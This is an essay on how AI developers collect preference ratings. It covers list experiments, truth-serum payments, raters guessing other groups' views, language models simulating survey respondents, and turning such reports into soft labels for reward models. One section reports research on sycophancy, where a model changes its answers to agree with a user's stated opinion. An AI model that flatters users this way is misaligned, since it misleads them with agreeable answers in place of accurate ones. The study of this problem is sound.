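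A reversal would be useful but imperfect evidence. If employees exaggerated their own use by 10 points and overestimated their colleagues' by 20, the gap would still be in the same direction as it was among the students, despite social desirability bias. Employees might also underestimate how much their colleagues use AI, just as people in other surveys underestimated how positive others were about it. That would produce a reversal even if everyone reported their own use honestly. The best check would be a record of actual use, such as logs from students who agreed to share them.

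### Hiding individual answers in a count

A list experiment protects respondents without asking them about anyone else. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one with 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. They randomly divided the students into three groups. The control group saw four statements about harmless things, such as having received a top mark in a subject or planning to take a summer course. Students reported only how many statements applied to them, not which ones.

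A second group saw the same four statements plus one about having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. Because the groups were random, the four harmless statements should have applied equally often in both, so any difference between the average counts came from the added statement:

2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237, or 23.7%

The third group's extra statement was about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. After the list, the researchers asked the control group directly about both kinds of cheating.

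| | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14.0 points (7.0) |
| Intends to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | −0.9 points (7.2) |

The past-cheating result is better evidence of underreporting than the Chicago gap, because no student had to guess what others did. The intention result is harder to explain. More than twice as many students openly admitted planning to cheat as admitted having cheated. The university fails students in the subject for a first offence and can expel them for repeated offences, but it cannot easily punish a plan, which may explain the difference. If so, the students who lied were more afraid of punishment than ashamed.

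The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the amount of hidden past cheating runs from almost nothing to about 28 points. The standard error of the list estimate is about five times that of the direct one, so matching the direct estimate's precision would have required roughly 22,000 students in the two groups instead of 924. Results for smaller groups are worse. The published differences imply an impossible cheating rate of about −10% among newly enrolled women.

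Careless answers can also inflate a list estimate. If a tenth of respondents picked a number at random, they would average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, which adds 5 points to the estimate. The intention list was just as long and agreed with the direct question, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap for past cheating. The method also relies on honest counting, and someone who doesn't want to admit the truth privately can leave the sensitive statement out of the count. Imas makes a similar point about surveys that use a random device to hide answers, such as a coin toss that determines whether a respondent should say yes regardless of the truth.

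An AI developer could use a list experiment to estimate how many people agree with a broad statement such as "I like a chatbot to take my side in an argument". The method is much less suitable for collecting ratings, because it needs hundreds of people for every statement. It also never reveals who agreed, so the developer could not link the preference to a rater's other answers.

### Which AI preferences people might hide

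Most choices between two AI answers are not embarrassing. For example, a rater has little reason to lie about preferring a shorter explanation of a tax form. Raters are probably more likely to misreport their preferences when a choice suggests that they are vain, prejudiced, lazy or dishonest, or when it could cost them paid work.

Flattery is an obvious candidate for asking about others, since few people would tell a researcher that they want a chatbot to praise them. Yet raters readily reveal this preference when they compare answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites earlier research showing that human evaluators often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. A rater who picks the agreeable answer can sincerely believe that it is more balanced or better written. Direct questions about what people want from AI are more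 exposed to social desirability bias. PRISM participants requested truthfulness more often than any other value in their written instructions, but it is also a respectable thing to request. Comparing people's instructions with their choices may reveal more about a taste for flattery than asking whether their friends enjoy it.

Raters are more likely to notice what a choice reveals about them when a user has asked for help with cheating, for sexual content or for an insulting joke about a minority. Some raters would like the chatbot to help but would choose a refusal, particularly if they think the company wants one. Asking what their friends would choose removes some of the pressure to do this. However, people make many such requests alone, and those who hide them from researchers probably hide them from friends too. If everyone does this, pluralistic ignorance makes reports about friends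 wrong as well. Raters may then guess from a stereotype or from a low opinion of other people.

Indirect questions are more promising for political and religious views. A rater who supports assisted dying in a devout town might pretend to prefer a neutral answer but know from private conversations that several friends also support it. An indirect question would help this rater to be frank, though it would help less if the friends had never discussed the subject.

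A developer can check whether raters hiding their preferences affects the data before redesigning a dataset. It could randomly assign raters to answer either under their normal working conditions or under stronger anonymity, with a promise that their choices will not affect future work. If the two groups choose alike, fear of the company is probably not distorting the ratings. The test would not detect preferences that people are unwilling to admit to themselves. And if a developer did learn that many people secretly enjoy flattery, it might still decide not to train a chatbot to flatter them.

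### Paying people for honest opinions

Another way to encourage honesty is to pay for it, but nobody can check whether a stated preference is true. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a payment rule that doesn't need to check, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone will answer. The answer then earns an information score:

Information score = ln(actual share who gave that answer / predicted share)

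The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose all the raters predict that 25% will choose answer B on assisted dying, but 40% do:

| Answer chosen | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 25% | ln(1.6) = +0.47 |
| A | 60% | 75% | ln(0.8) = −0.22 |

Answer A is more popular, but raters who choose B earn more because B is more common than people predicted. Raters therefore gain nothing just by siding with the majority.

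Each rater also receives a prediction score, which is highest when the prediction matches the actual result. With two answers it is

Prediction score = actual share of A × ln(predicted A / actual A) + actual share of B × ln(predicted B / actual B)

This score uses the rater's own predicted shares. Predicting 40% for B scores zero, the maximum, while predicting 25% scores −0.05 and predicting 10% scores −0.31. If the two scores have equal weight, a rater who chose B and predicted 25% gets a total of about +0.42, and one who chose A with the same prediction gets −0.28. The raters' totals sum to zero, so a developer would have to pay every rater a flat fee as well to avoid charging half the panel.

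The rule rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Under Dawes's formula, a rater who prefers B and knows nothing else should expect two-thirds of people to prefer B, while a rater who prefers A should expect only one-third to prefer B. If two-thirds of raters predict 67% and the rest predict 33%, the average prediction is about 56%. The rater who prefers B therefore expects B to be more common than predicted, and A to be less common. If everyone else is honest, that rater's expected score, averaged over all possible levels of support for B, is +0.14 for answering B and −0.63 for answering A.

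This result holds only if raters start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide and update them sensibly in light of their own preferences. People with different preferences must also end up making different predictions, and there must be many raters who care about their scores. Even then, raters do best by being honest when everyone else is, but honesty is not the only stable arrangement. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, on a question with two answers, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe scores as well as an honest group, though such a conspiracy is unlikely among strangers. They also show that a group whose members all give the same answer, and predict that they will, earns nothing.

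The assumption of shared starting beliefs is a bigger problem for pluralistic data. A devout rater in a secular country may know that most people disagree with them about assisted dying. They would not treat their own view as evidence that many others share it, so the calculation above no longer applies. If everyone knew exactly how opinion divided, every answer would score zero, so raters would get no reward for honesty.

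Raters who know about the public's mistakes could even raise their scores by lying. Americans guessed that support for the carbon tax was 37%, when it was actually 67%. If those guesses had set the predicted shares, supporting the tax would have scored about +0.59 and opposing it −0.65, so an opponent who had read the polls would score higher by claiming to support it. Raters who see their scores after each batch of comparisons could learn to do the same without reading any polls.

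The truth serum also doesn't make honest answers less embarrassing. A bonus of a few cents may persuade a rater to think harder, but probably not to reveal a prejudice to an employer. Paying raters according to their answers also requires linking each answer to a rater, which may make raters feel less anonymous. The truth serum is therefore better suited to discouraging careless or strategic answers than to getting people to admit shameful views.

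### Popular answers and surprisingly popular ones

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) also compares actual and predicted shares, in order to choose the correct answer to a question. It proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, most Americans in the study wrongly answered yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who answered no probably knew that the capital was Harrisburg, and they expected to be outvoted. "No" therefore received more votes than predicted, so the rule selects it.

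The paper explains this with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People who know these figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict something between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said yes than predicted, even though a majority did.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on the general knowledge questions, which were the ones answered by crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little chance to overturn a majority. Many AI raters come from similar platforms, so their predictions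 might be equally uninformative, although the smaller improvement could also be due to the questions.

All 490 questions had a correct answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest that the rule could also help with artistic merit, legal disputes and other questions that nobody can verify, but their proof concerns the best answer given the available evidence, and a pluralistic dataset does not assume that there is one. In the assisted dying example, the rule would select answer B, which 40% of raters prefer, because they expected only 25% to prefer it. On a geography question, that gap would suggest that a minority knew something, but here it may show only that people who prefer B keep quiet about it. The rule would favour whichever view the public underestimates and discard the preference of the 60% who chose A.

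Some judgments of AI answers are factually right or wrong. A developer could reasonably use the rule to check whether answer A describes the law on assisted dying accurately, since a few raters may know the law while most are guessing. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) adapted the idea to combine the outputs of several classification programs, and there too each item had a correct label.

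Truth-serum payments can apply to opinions because they don't require anyone to pick a winning answer. A developer could pay raters according to their information and prediction scores, still record that 60% preferred A and 40% preferred B, and use the predictions to see which groups misjudge each other. But if the developer uses the predictions to pick a winning answer, raters who care about the outcome have a reason to falsify them. A supporter of B could predict a very low share for B to make its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues recommend truth-serum payments on controversial topics partly to discourage this.

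### Language models as respondents

Recent studies have applied both ideas to language models. Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum as a training reward against sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's stated opinion, and trained a small model on 800 of them. The model produced 64 responses to each question, each with an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers scored the responses against one another with the truth serum and trained the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones, without ever telling it which answers were correct.

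Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of the test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The method did about as well as two existing methods that train on correct answers and better than a third, but it used much more computing power. The researchers used only 100 test questions and trained each version of the model once.

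It is less clear whether the predictions about others were essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding accurate predictions but kept the information score, the improvement disappeared. But a different rule, which requires no predictions and rewards rarer answers more, also reduced sycophancy. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers was responsible. The experiment also concerns facts, so it shows only that the model became better at sticking to what it had learned when a user disagreed. Whether human raters would be franker about their preferences, and what the model should say when users disagree about values, remain untested.

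Researchers also simulate survey respondents by giving a language model a person's age, politics and other traits and asking it to answer as that person. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 such profiles from a 2020 American election survey and put ten of its questions to three models. The models gave socially approved answers more often than the real respondents had. The researchers then replaced wording like "What do you think?" with questions about what "this respondent" would think, and made some questions and answer options more neutral.

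The new wording brought two of the three models closer to the human answers overall, but most of the gains varied too much across the ten questions to suggest that they would extend to other questions. Rewording the questions in the third person, with no other change, worked more consistently. It reduced the excess of approved answers for two models and brought one of them closer to the human distribution. Asking the models to be sincere or to reason analytically had no systematic benefit.

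This third-person wording asks about one imaginary person, not the respondent's friends or community, and the model has no reputation to protect. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the bias comes largely from developers training models not to express harmful stereotypes. The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on every question they classified, so changing the wording could partly shift the simulated respondents' politics.

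The result is still relevant to developers who use simulated raters for preference data, because a small change in wording can alter the apparent preferences of a population. But the human answers used for comparison were also first-person reports. If people in the original survey hid unpopular opinions from the interviewer, a simulation that matched their answers perfectly would miss those opinions too.

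## Labelling text on behalf of another group

In vicarious annotation, raters label an item as they think members of another group would. For example, a Democrat guesses whether Republicans would find a comment offensive. This question is more specific than asking what friends or the public think. Most of the evidence concerns offensive comments rather than choices between AI answers, but the work is similar because paid raters in both cases quickly judge one short text after another.

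*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that if one group can predict another's labels, a developer can recruit fewer raters from the second group. If it can't, the developer has to find a group that can or recruit from every group. Recruiting fewer raters would help because some groups are scarce on crowdwork sites. In the pilot study for the first dataset of this kind, 66% of the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents.

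### Who predicted whom

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) introduced that dataset, VOICED, which contains 2,310 YouTube comments on videos by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 600 contained the word "gun", 600 contained "abortion", and 1,110 came from the channels' comments in general. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each political group. The 753 raters were 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. They said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought the other two groups would find it. The researchers then compared each group's majority guess about another group with that other group's own majority label.

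They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two groups each call 70% of comments offensive, they would agree on 58% of comments by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

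The table gives two kappas for each pair of groups. "Guess" compares the guessers' predictions with the target group's labels. "Own label" compares what the guessers themselves found offensive with the target group's labels.

| Guessers and target | General comments, guess | General comments, own label | Abortion comments, guess | Abortion comments, own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans about Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
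| Independents about Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Democrats about Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents about Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Democrats about Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Republicans about Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On general comments, Republicans were the worst at predicting both other groups and the hardest to predict. For example, Republicans expected Independents to find a comment saying that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection should be in prison offensive, but Independents did not. Most differences between groups are small, however. With 1,110 comments and the rates of agreement in the earlier example, kappa has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap like the one between 0.37 and 0.35 could easily be due to chance.

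On general comments, people's guesses about another group's labels matched that group's actual labels no better than the guessers' own labels did (the average kappa was 0.39 for both). On abortion, the guesses did worse than the guessers' own labels in all six pairs, though four of the differences were small. The two larger differences were between Independents and Republicans, who largely took offence at the same comments about abortion (0.36) but guessed each other's labels much less accurately (0.15 and 0.18). They may have exaggerated how differently the other group would react. A developer would have estimated the other group's labels better by asking the guessers what offended them personally. Guesses about assisted dying would probably turn out more like those about abortion than those about general comments.

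The gun comments provide little evidence, because the three groups' own labels agreed no better than chance (kappa −0.04 to −0.01). If Democrats and Republicans had consistently taken offence at opposite comments, kappa would be clearly negative. Values this near zero suggest that the labels were mostly noise, or that almost every comment received the same label.

### Agreement without accuracy

The highest agreement on general comments, 0.49, was between Democrats and Independents about what Republicans would find offensive. But their guesses matched Republicans' own labels at only 0.37 and 0.35, so a panel of Democrats and Independents would produce consistent labels for Republicans that were often wrong. The gap was much wider for abortion, where Independents and Republicans agreed at 0.57 about which comments would offend Democrats, but their guesses matched Democrats' own labels no better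 than chance.

Developers often judge label quality by how well raters agree. When independent raters give their own judgment on a plain fact, such as whether a picture contains a dog, they seldom make the same mistake, so agreement is good evidence that the label is correct. But raters who guess about another group can agree because they share a stereotype, as people do about national character.

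The Democrats' own labels for abortion comments may also have been unreliable. Each label was the majority verdict of perhaps six or seven people, and if a different six would have reached a different verdict, nobody could have predicted it. The method would still be misleading in that case, because the outsiders' agreement with one another would suggest that Democrats' reactions were predictable when they were not. The only way to detect either problem is to collect some labels from members of the target group, preferably enough to see how well they agree with each other.

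### Why Independents guessed better

Pandita and colleagues reanalysed VOICED using individual ratings instead of majority verdicts, and pooled all three kinds of comment. Their main measures were Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works with any number of raters, and a version of alpha that compares raters from different groups.

| Target group | Members with one another | Democrats' guesses | Republicans' guesses | Independents' guesses |
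|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | – | 0.140 | 0.183 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.127 | – | 0.163 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.145 | 0.171 | – |

Independents predicted each party's labels better than the other party did. Their guesses agreed with individual members of each party slightly more than those members agreed with one another. Much of the apparent failure of vicarious annotation is therefore disagreement within the target group, which no informant could remove.

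The ranking differs from the one in the original study, where Republicans were the worst predictors and Democrats were marginally better than Independents at predicting Republicans. The abortion comments, which the earlier ranking left out, probably explain some of the change. On that subject, Independents were clearly better than Democrats at predicting Republicans (0.15 against −0.01).

Pandita and colleagues suggest that Independents include fewer people with extreme views, and note that Independents split their votes between the parties. Independents may not need special insight into either party to guess its labels. People who guess partly from their own reactions will make smaller errors if those reactions are typical, and Independents' own labels agreed more with those of all other raters (0.178) than Republicans' (0.154) or Democrats' (0.148) did. If this explains how well Independents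 guess, a developer could use their first-person labels and skip the guessing.

Guessing for another group also changed how much members of each group agreed with one another. When Republicans rated comments for themselves, an average of 82.4% chose the most popular label. This rose to 85.5% when they guessed for Democrats and 83.2% when they guessed for Independents. Independents agreed more when they guessed for Democrats (from 87.2% to 88.6%) but less when they guessed for Republicans (86.3%). Democrats agreed less when they guessed for Republicans (from 81.5% to 79.7%). Pandita and colleagues write that Democrats agreed more when they guessed for Independents, but the share choosing the most popular label did not change and alpha fell from 0.176 to 0.143. All these changes are small and could be due to chance. If the Republican result is real, Republicans agreed more about what offends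 Democrats than about what offends themselves, although they guessed Democrats' views less accurately than Independents did.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents can stand in for both parties and that a developer with a limited budget might recruit slightly more of them. But Independents were the smallest group in the pilot study. Democrats, the largest, were less accurate than Independents when guessing about Republicans, and less accurate than Republicans when guessing about Independents. Pandita and colleagues also warn against relying on typical raters where people use coded insults, which may offend a small group without anyone else noticing.

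A party label can also hide divisions within the party. The most popular label among Democratic women had an agreement score of only 0.085 with that of all other raters, compared with 0.321 for Democrats as a whole. After the researchers removed 25 raters who seldom agreed with others, the women's score rose to 0.206, so a few unusual or careless raters may explain some of the difference. Removing them also raised almost all the other agreement scores and left Independents ahead in predicting both parties. However, removing raters who disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining raters are right.

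### Judging AI images for oneself and for others

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a large dataset that applies a similar question to AI-generated images. The researchers recruited raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and used the ratings of 637 of them in the main results. The raters judged 1,000 images, together with the prompts that produced them, by answering both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale.

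Groups differed less when rating harm to others than when rating harm to themselves. If a researcher picked a woman's rating and a man's rating at random, the chance that the woman's was higher was 55% for harm to oneself and 52% for harm to others, where 50% would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the figure fell from 57% to 53%. The differences should shrink if everybody is describing the same "others", but the remaining gap suggests that raters still project some of their own reactions. A developer who asked only about harm to others would lose part of the disagreement that a pluralistic dataset should record.

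Raters also gave higher harm scores for others than for themselves. If "others" meant people like the rest of the panel, the raters on average overestimated how easily images upset people. They may instead have been thinking of whoever would find the image most harmful. The question doesn't name a group, so the researchers had no labels to check the answers against. A question about a named group would avoid this ambiguity.

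### Members against outsiders

VOICED can't show whether belonging to a group helps people describe it, because nobody in the study guessed for their own group. A religious conservative who reports what religious conservatives think of an answer about assisted dying is giving neither a first-person answer nor a vicarious annotation. Such insiders usually know more members than an outsider does, but they may assume the whole group resembles their own congregation.

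In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked crowdworkers to estimate what share of a group had chosen each answer to a question. Some questions came from American opinion surveys, and the groups for these were Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. Others asked how likely people were to read particular books. Half of the tasks gave only the group's name, while the rest also showed how its members had answered five similar questions.

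The error is the share of the group that the estimate puts in the wrong place. If a group splits 60–40 and someone estimates 45–55, the error is 0.15.

| Questions | Information about the group | Insiders' error | Outsiders' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey opinions | Name only | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Survey opinions | Name and five real results | 0.283 | 0.278 |
| Interest in books | Name only | 0.281 | 0.273 |
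| Interest in books | Name and five real results | 0.236 | 0.237 |

None of the differences between insiders and outsiders was statistically significant. Seeing real survey results helped more than belonging to the group, reducing outsiders' errors by about 0.04 for both kinds of question. A developer who has some survey data on a group could therefore show it to raters before they guess. However, most Americans know many men, women, Democrats and Republicans, so outsiders may do much worse at describing a small or insular community.

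Strangers identified the emotions in social media posts slightly better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 people, who said which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed. Three strangers who shared all three traits with the writer labelled each post, as did three who differed in at least two. The researchers scored the labels from 0 to 1, rewarding matches with the writer's emotions and penalising wrong ones. The similar strangers scored 0.32 and the others 0.28. This suggests that sharing these traits with someone helps only a little in understanding them, though the study tested how well people read one person's feelings rather than how well they estimate the division of opinion in a group.

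### Whether language models guess better than outsiders

A developer could also ask a language model what a group thinks. In 2023, Weerasooriya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a member of one political party and judge whether a comment would offend a member of another. Its answers were closer to those of automatic classifiers than to those of human raters. Models have improved greatly since then, and later research shows that how the question is asked matters almost as much as which model is used.

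Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that models estimate a group's opinions better when asked what percentage of the group would choose each answer than when asked to role-play its members. Asked for percentages, GPT-4 had an error of 0.204 on the survey and book questions, compared with 0.250 for the crowdworkers' averaged estimates. The published figures imply that giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of about 0.30, so the crowdworkers' knowledge of the groups reduced the error of a blind guess by only about a sixth. Meister and colleagues were unimpressed that models could beat such weak estimates, but a developer considering vicarious annotation would be paying people for the same kind of work.

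*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 American survey. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated how the public and six groups, including Republicans and Protestants, had answered, with an average error of 0.142. Assigning each answer an equal share would have given an error of 0.271, so the model cut the error by nearly half. The comparison with Meister's crowdworkers is rough because this study used different questions and had no human guessers. The model may also have seen some of the survey's results in its training data.

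Role-play was much less successful. Three smaller models, all trained to act as assistants, answered as individual members of each group, and the researchers added up the answers. The errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.46, worse than assuming equal shares, and the models' answers showed differences between groups about twice as large as the real ones. Versions of the same models without assistant training made smaller errors (0.25 to 0.27) and understated the differences by about 30%.

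*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a more extreme exaggeration. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation among simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. Simulated raters like these could lead a developer to believe that liberals and conservatives want completely different chatbots.

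Other models barely change their answers when the group changes. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. Race had the weakest effect. *SimBench* (2025) also found that models predicted specific groups less well than the general population, though it tested this on questions where groups differed most. A developer can't assume that naming a group in the prompt will produce that group's opinions.

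The most recent results are better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group's answer and the national one that were too large to be sampling noise. The models got the direction right for 79–83% of them, counting an answer that stayed at the national figure as half right. When they moved away from the national figure, they were right 87–88% of the time. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%. The average error was only about 0.06, but this can't be compared with the earlier studies, because a model that starts from the national result has much less to predict.

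A current model that gives percentages is probably a better source on the well-surveyed opinions of large groups than an outsider on a crowdwork site. The evidence is weaker for judgments of individual texts. Li and colleagues found that five models from 2023 and 2024, voting together, identified authors' emotions better than strangers of either kind (0.40, against 0.32 and 0.28). *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (Pihulski and Kocoń, 2025) found that larger reasoning models responded more consistently to different political viewpoints when judging whether tweets were offensive. But a model can vary its answers consistently with the viewpoint and still be wrong about the people who hold it, just as Weerasooriya's Democrats and Independents were consistent but wrong about Republicans.

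*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asks a model what percentage of a demographic group would rate a comment as toxic. This is a better starting point than asking for one verdict per group, because an estimate of 60%, for example, at least allows for disagreement within the group. For the answers on assisted dying, a developer could ask both human raters and a model what percentage of religious conservatives would prefer answer A. Neither human raters nor models have a proven record of estimating a group's preferences between AI answers.

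### What a group thinks and what others think it thinks

Language models learn about groups from text, and much of the text that mentions a group comes from people outside it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) tested how this affects four older models by comparing their answers as a member of a group with real members' answers and with outsiders' imitations. When models answered as a White person, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person. The paper suggests that White people rarely mention being White, so text that mentions it often comes from somebody else.

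Models may learn what the public gets wrong about a group along with what it gets right. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) cites research in which American partisans overestimated how extremely the other party viewed them. Partisans also write much of the text about politics, so a model can learn such exaggerations from it. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and did so more than human guessers.

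Models can reproduce mistaken beliefs when asked for them. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict people's guesses in the global climate survey about how many of their compatriots would give part of their income. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong by 7.6 percentage points on average. When the researchers also gave it the share who were actually willing, the error fell to 5.4 points, so the model had learned that people underestimate their compatriots' willingness, and roughly by how much.

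The researchers asked for the public's belief and supplied the true figure themselves, so this result doesn't show that models confuse the two. The risk arises when a developer asks what a group thinks and the model reports what outsiders believe the group thinks. A developer could test for this with unpublished pairs of AI answers about assisted dying. Some religious conservatives would choose between the answers in each pair, outsiders would guess what share of religious conservatives preferred each one, and the model would estimate the same share. If the model's estimates were closer to the outsiders' guesses than to the members' own choices, it would be repeating the outsiders' mistakes.

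## Turning reports about communities into preference data

A developer who asks raters about their communities has to turn their reports into labels that a model can learn from. The steps are simple, but small choices in them can change which of two responses the model learns to favour.

### From a question to a training label

The developer first has to decide whose preferences a label should describe. "Your friends" refers to different people for each rater, so the developer has to combine reports about many groups of friends to estimate a country's preferences. A developer interested in one group, such as religious conservatives, can ask raters about the religious conservatives they know, as long as raters can answer that they know none.

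With the wording suggested earlier, raters report how many people they have heard give a view, and how many of those would prefer answer A. The developer should store both numbers rather than just a percentage, along with any "don't know" and the rater's own choice. Asking for the rater's own choice takes little extra time and makes later corrections possible. However, a rater who has just chosen A may report more support for A among friends, so the developer should randomise the order of the questions and check whether it affects the answers.

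Suppose three raters compare the two answers on assisted dying:

| Rater | Own choice | Contacts reported on | Contacts who would prefer A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 2 | A | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 3 | B | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The raters' own choices put support for A at 67%, while the average of the three circle reports is 45%. A reward model can learn from either figure if the developer trains it with a soft label:

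Loss = −[q log σ(d) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))]

Here q is the reported share who prefer A, d is the reward for A minus the reward for B, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers A. The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals q, at d = ln(q / (1 − q)). The raters' own choices give q = 0.67 and d = 0.69, while the circle reports give q = 0.45 and d = −0.20. B then gets the higher reward, so reinforcement learning would push the chatbot towards B instead of A.

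The table doesn't show which result is right. The first two raters may like A more than most people do, and may have described their more sceptical friends accurately. Or the third rater may have misjudged 16 people. With only three raters, either result could also be due to chance.

The way the developer weights the reports changes the result again:

| Method | Estimated share for A | Best-fitting d |
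|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 67% | 0.69 |
| Circle reports, each rater counted equally | 45% | −0.20 |
| Circle reports, each contact counted equally | 40% | −0.41 |
| Circle reports with the correction for homophily | 32% | −0.75 |

Counting each contact equally gives the first rater, who reported on only five people, less influence. The last row combines raters' own choices with their circle reports, using the formula for two groups with equal numbers of contacts. A real project would also weight the raters by age, education and other traits to match the population. The developer should choose the method before seeing the results, because with four estimates to pick from, they could probably find one that supports the result they prefer.

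The developer can train on the reports without averaging them first. The loss is linear in q, so training on the three shares separately gives the same best-fitting d as training on their average. Averaging also loses information. An average q of 0.45 could mean that every circle is split almost evenly, or that some circles strongly favour A and others strongly favour B. A developer who wants a steerable model needs to know which, so it makes sense to keep every report and the traits of the rater who gave it.

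A soft label also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, since 45% from three raters produces the same loss as 45% from 300. To account for this, the developer can multiply the loss for each pair by a weight that increases with the number of raters. Counting every reported friend as a full vote would give the reports too much weight, because friends tend to think alike.

### Mixing cheap labels with direct answers

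Developers could also use reports about communities for most pairs and spend their remaining budget on first-person answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar mixture, with an AI model's predictions in place of the community reports. The model predicted the probability that each of many simulated people, or personas, would prefer one answer to another. The researchers used the persona's actual choice for 20% of the comparisons and kept the prediction as a soft label for the rest. They trained a language model on both with the loss above, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

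The method selects which choices to reveal by estimating how wrong each prediction about a persona is and how much an improvement for that persona is worth. In one setting, members of a chosen group that made up 10% of the personas counted double, which gave the group about 18% of the total weight. This setting also gave priority to personas whose preferences the existing labels captured poorly. On a scale where 1 means perfect labels, improving the labels of a persona at 0.7 counted about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for one at 0.8.

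With these priorities, revealing a fifth of the choices closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training only on AI predictions and training only on actual choices. But the "actual" preferences were synthetic too, so the experiment shows how to divide a budget rather than how well the result would serve people. A developer who replaced the AI predictions with circle reports would also need a way to tell which communities the raters described badly. Ding and colleagues estimated the errors by consulting three other AI models, but that method would be less useful if the models shared the raters' misconceptions.

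### Datasets that already ask what other people think

Some datasets for training AI already contain expectation questions. For a dataset of everyday social norms, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, had crowdworkers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Workers then answered a series of questions about each rule, including "What portion of people probably agree" with it. They chose from five options:

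- under 1% (almost no one)
- about 5–25% (people occasionally think this)
- about 50% (controversial)
- about 75–90% (a common belief)
- over 90% (universally true)

These ranges make the question easier to answer, but they would work badly for comparing two AI answers. A worker who thought 45% of people preferred answer A and another who thought 60% did would probably both choose "about 50%", even though they disagree about which answer most people prefer. A share of 67%, the level of American support for a carbon tax, falls in the gap between two options.

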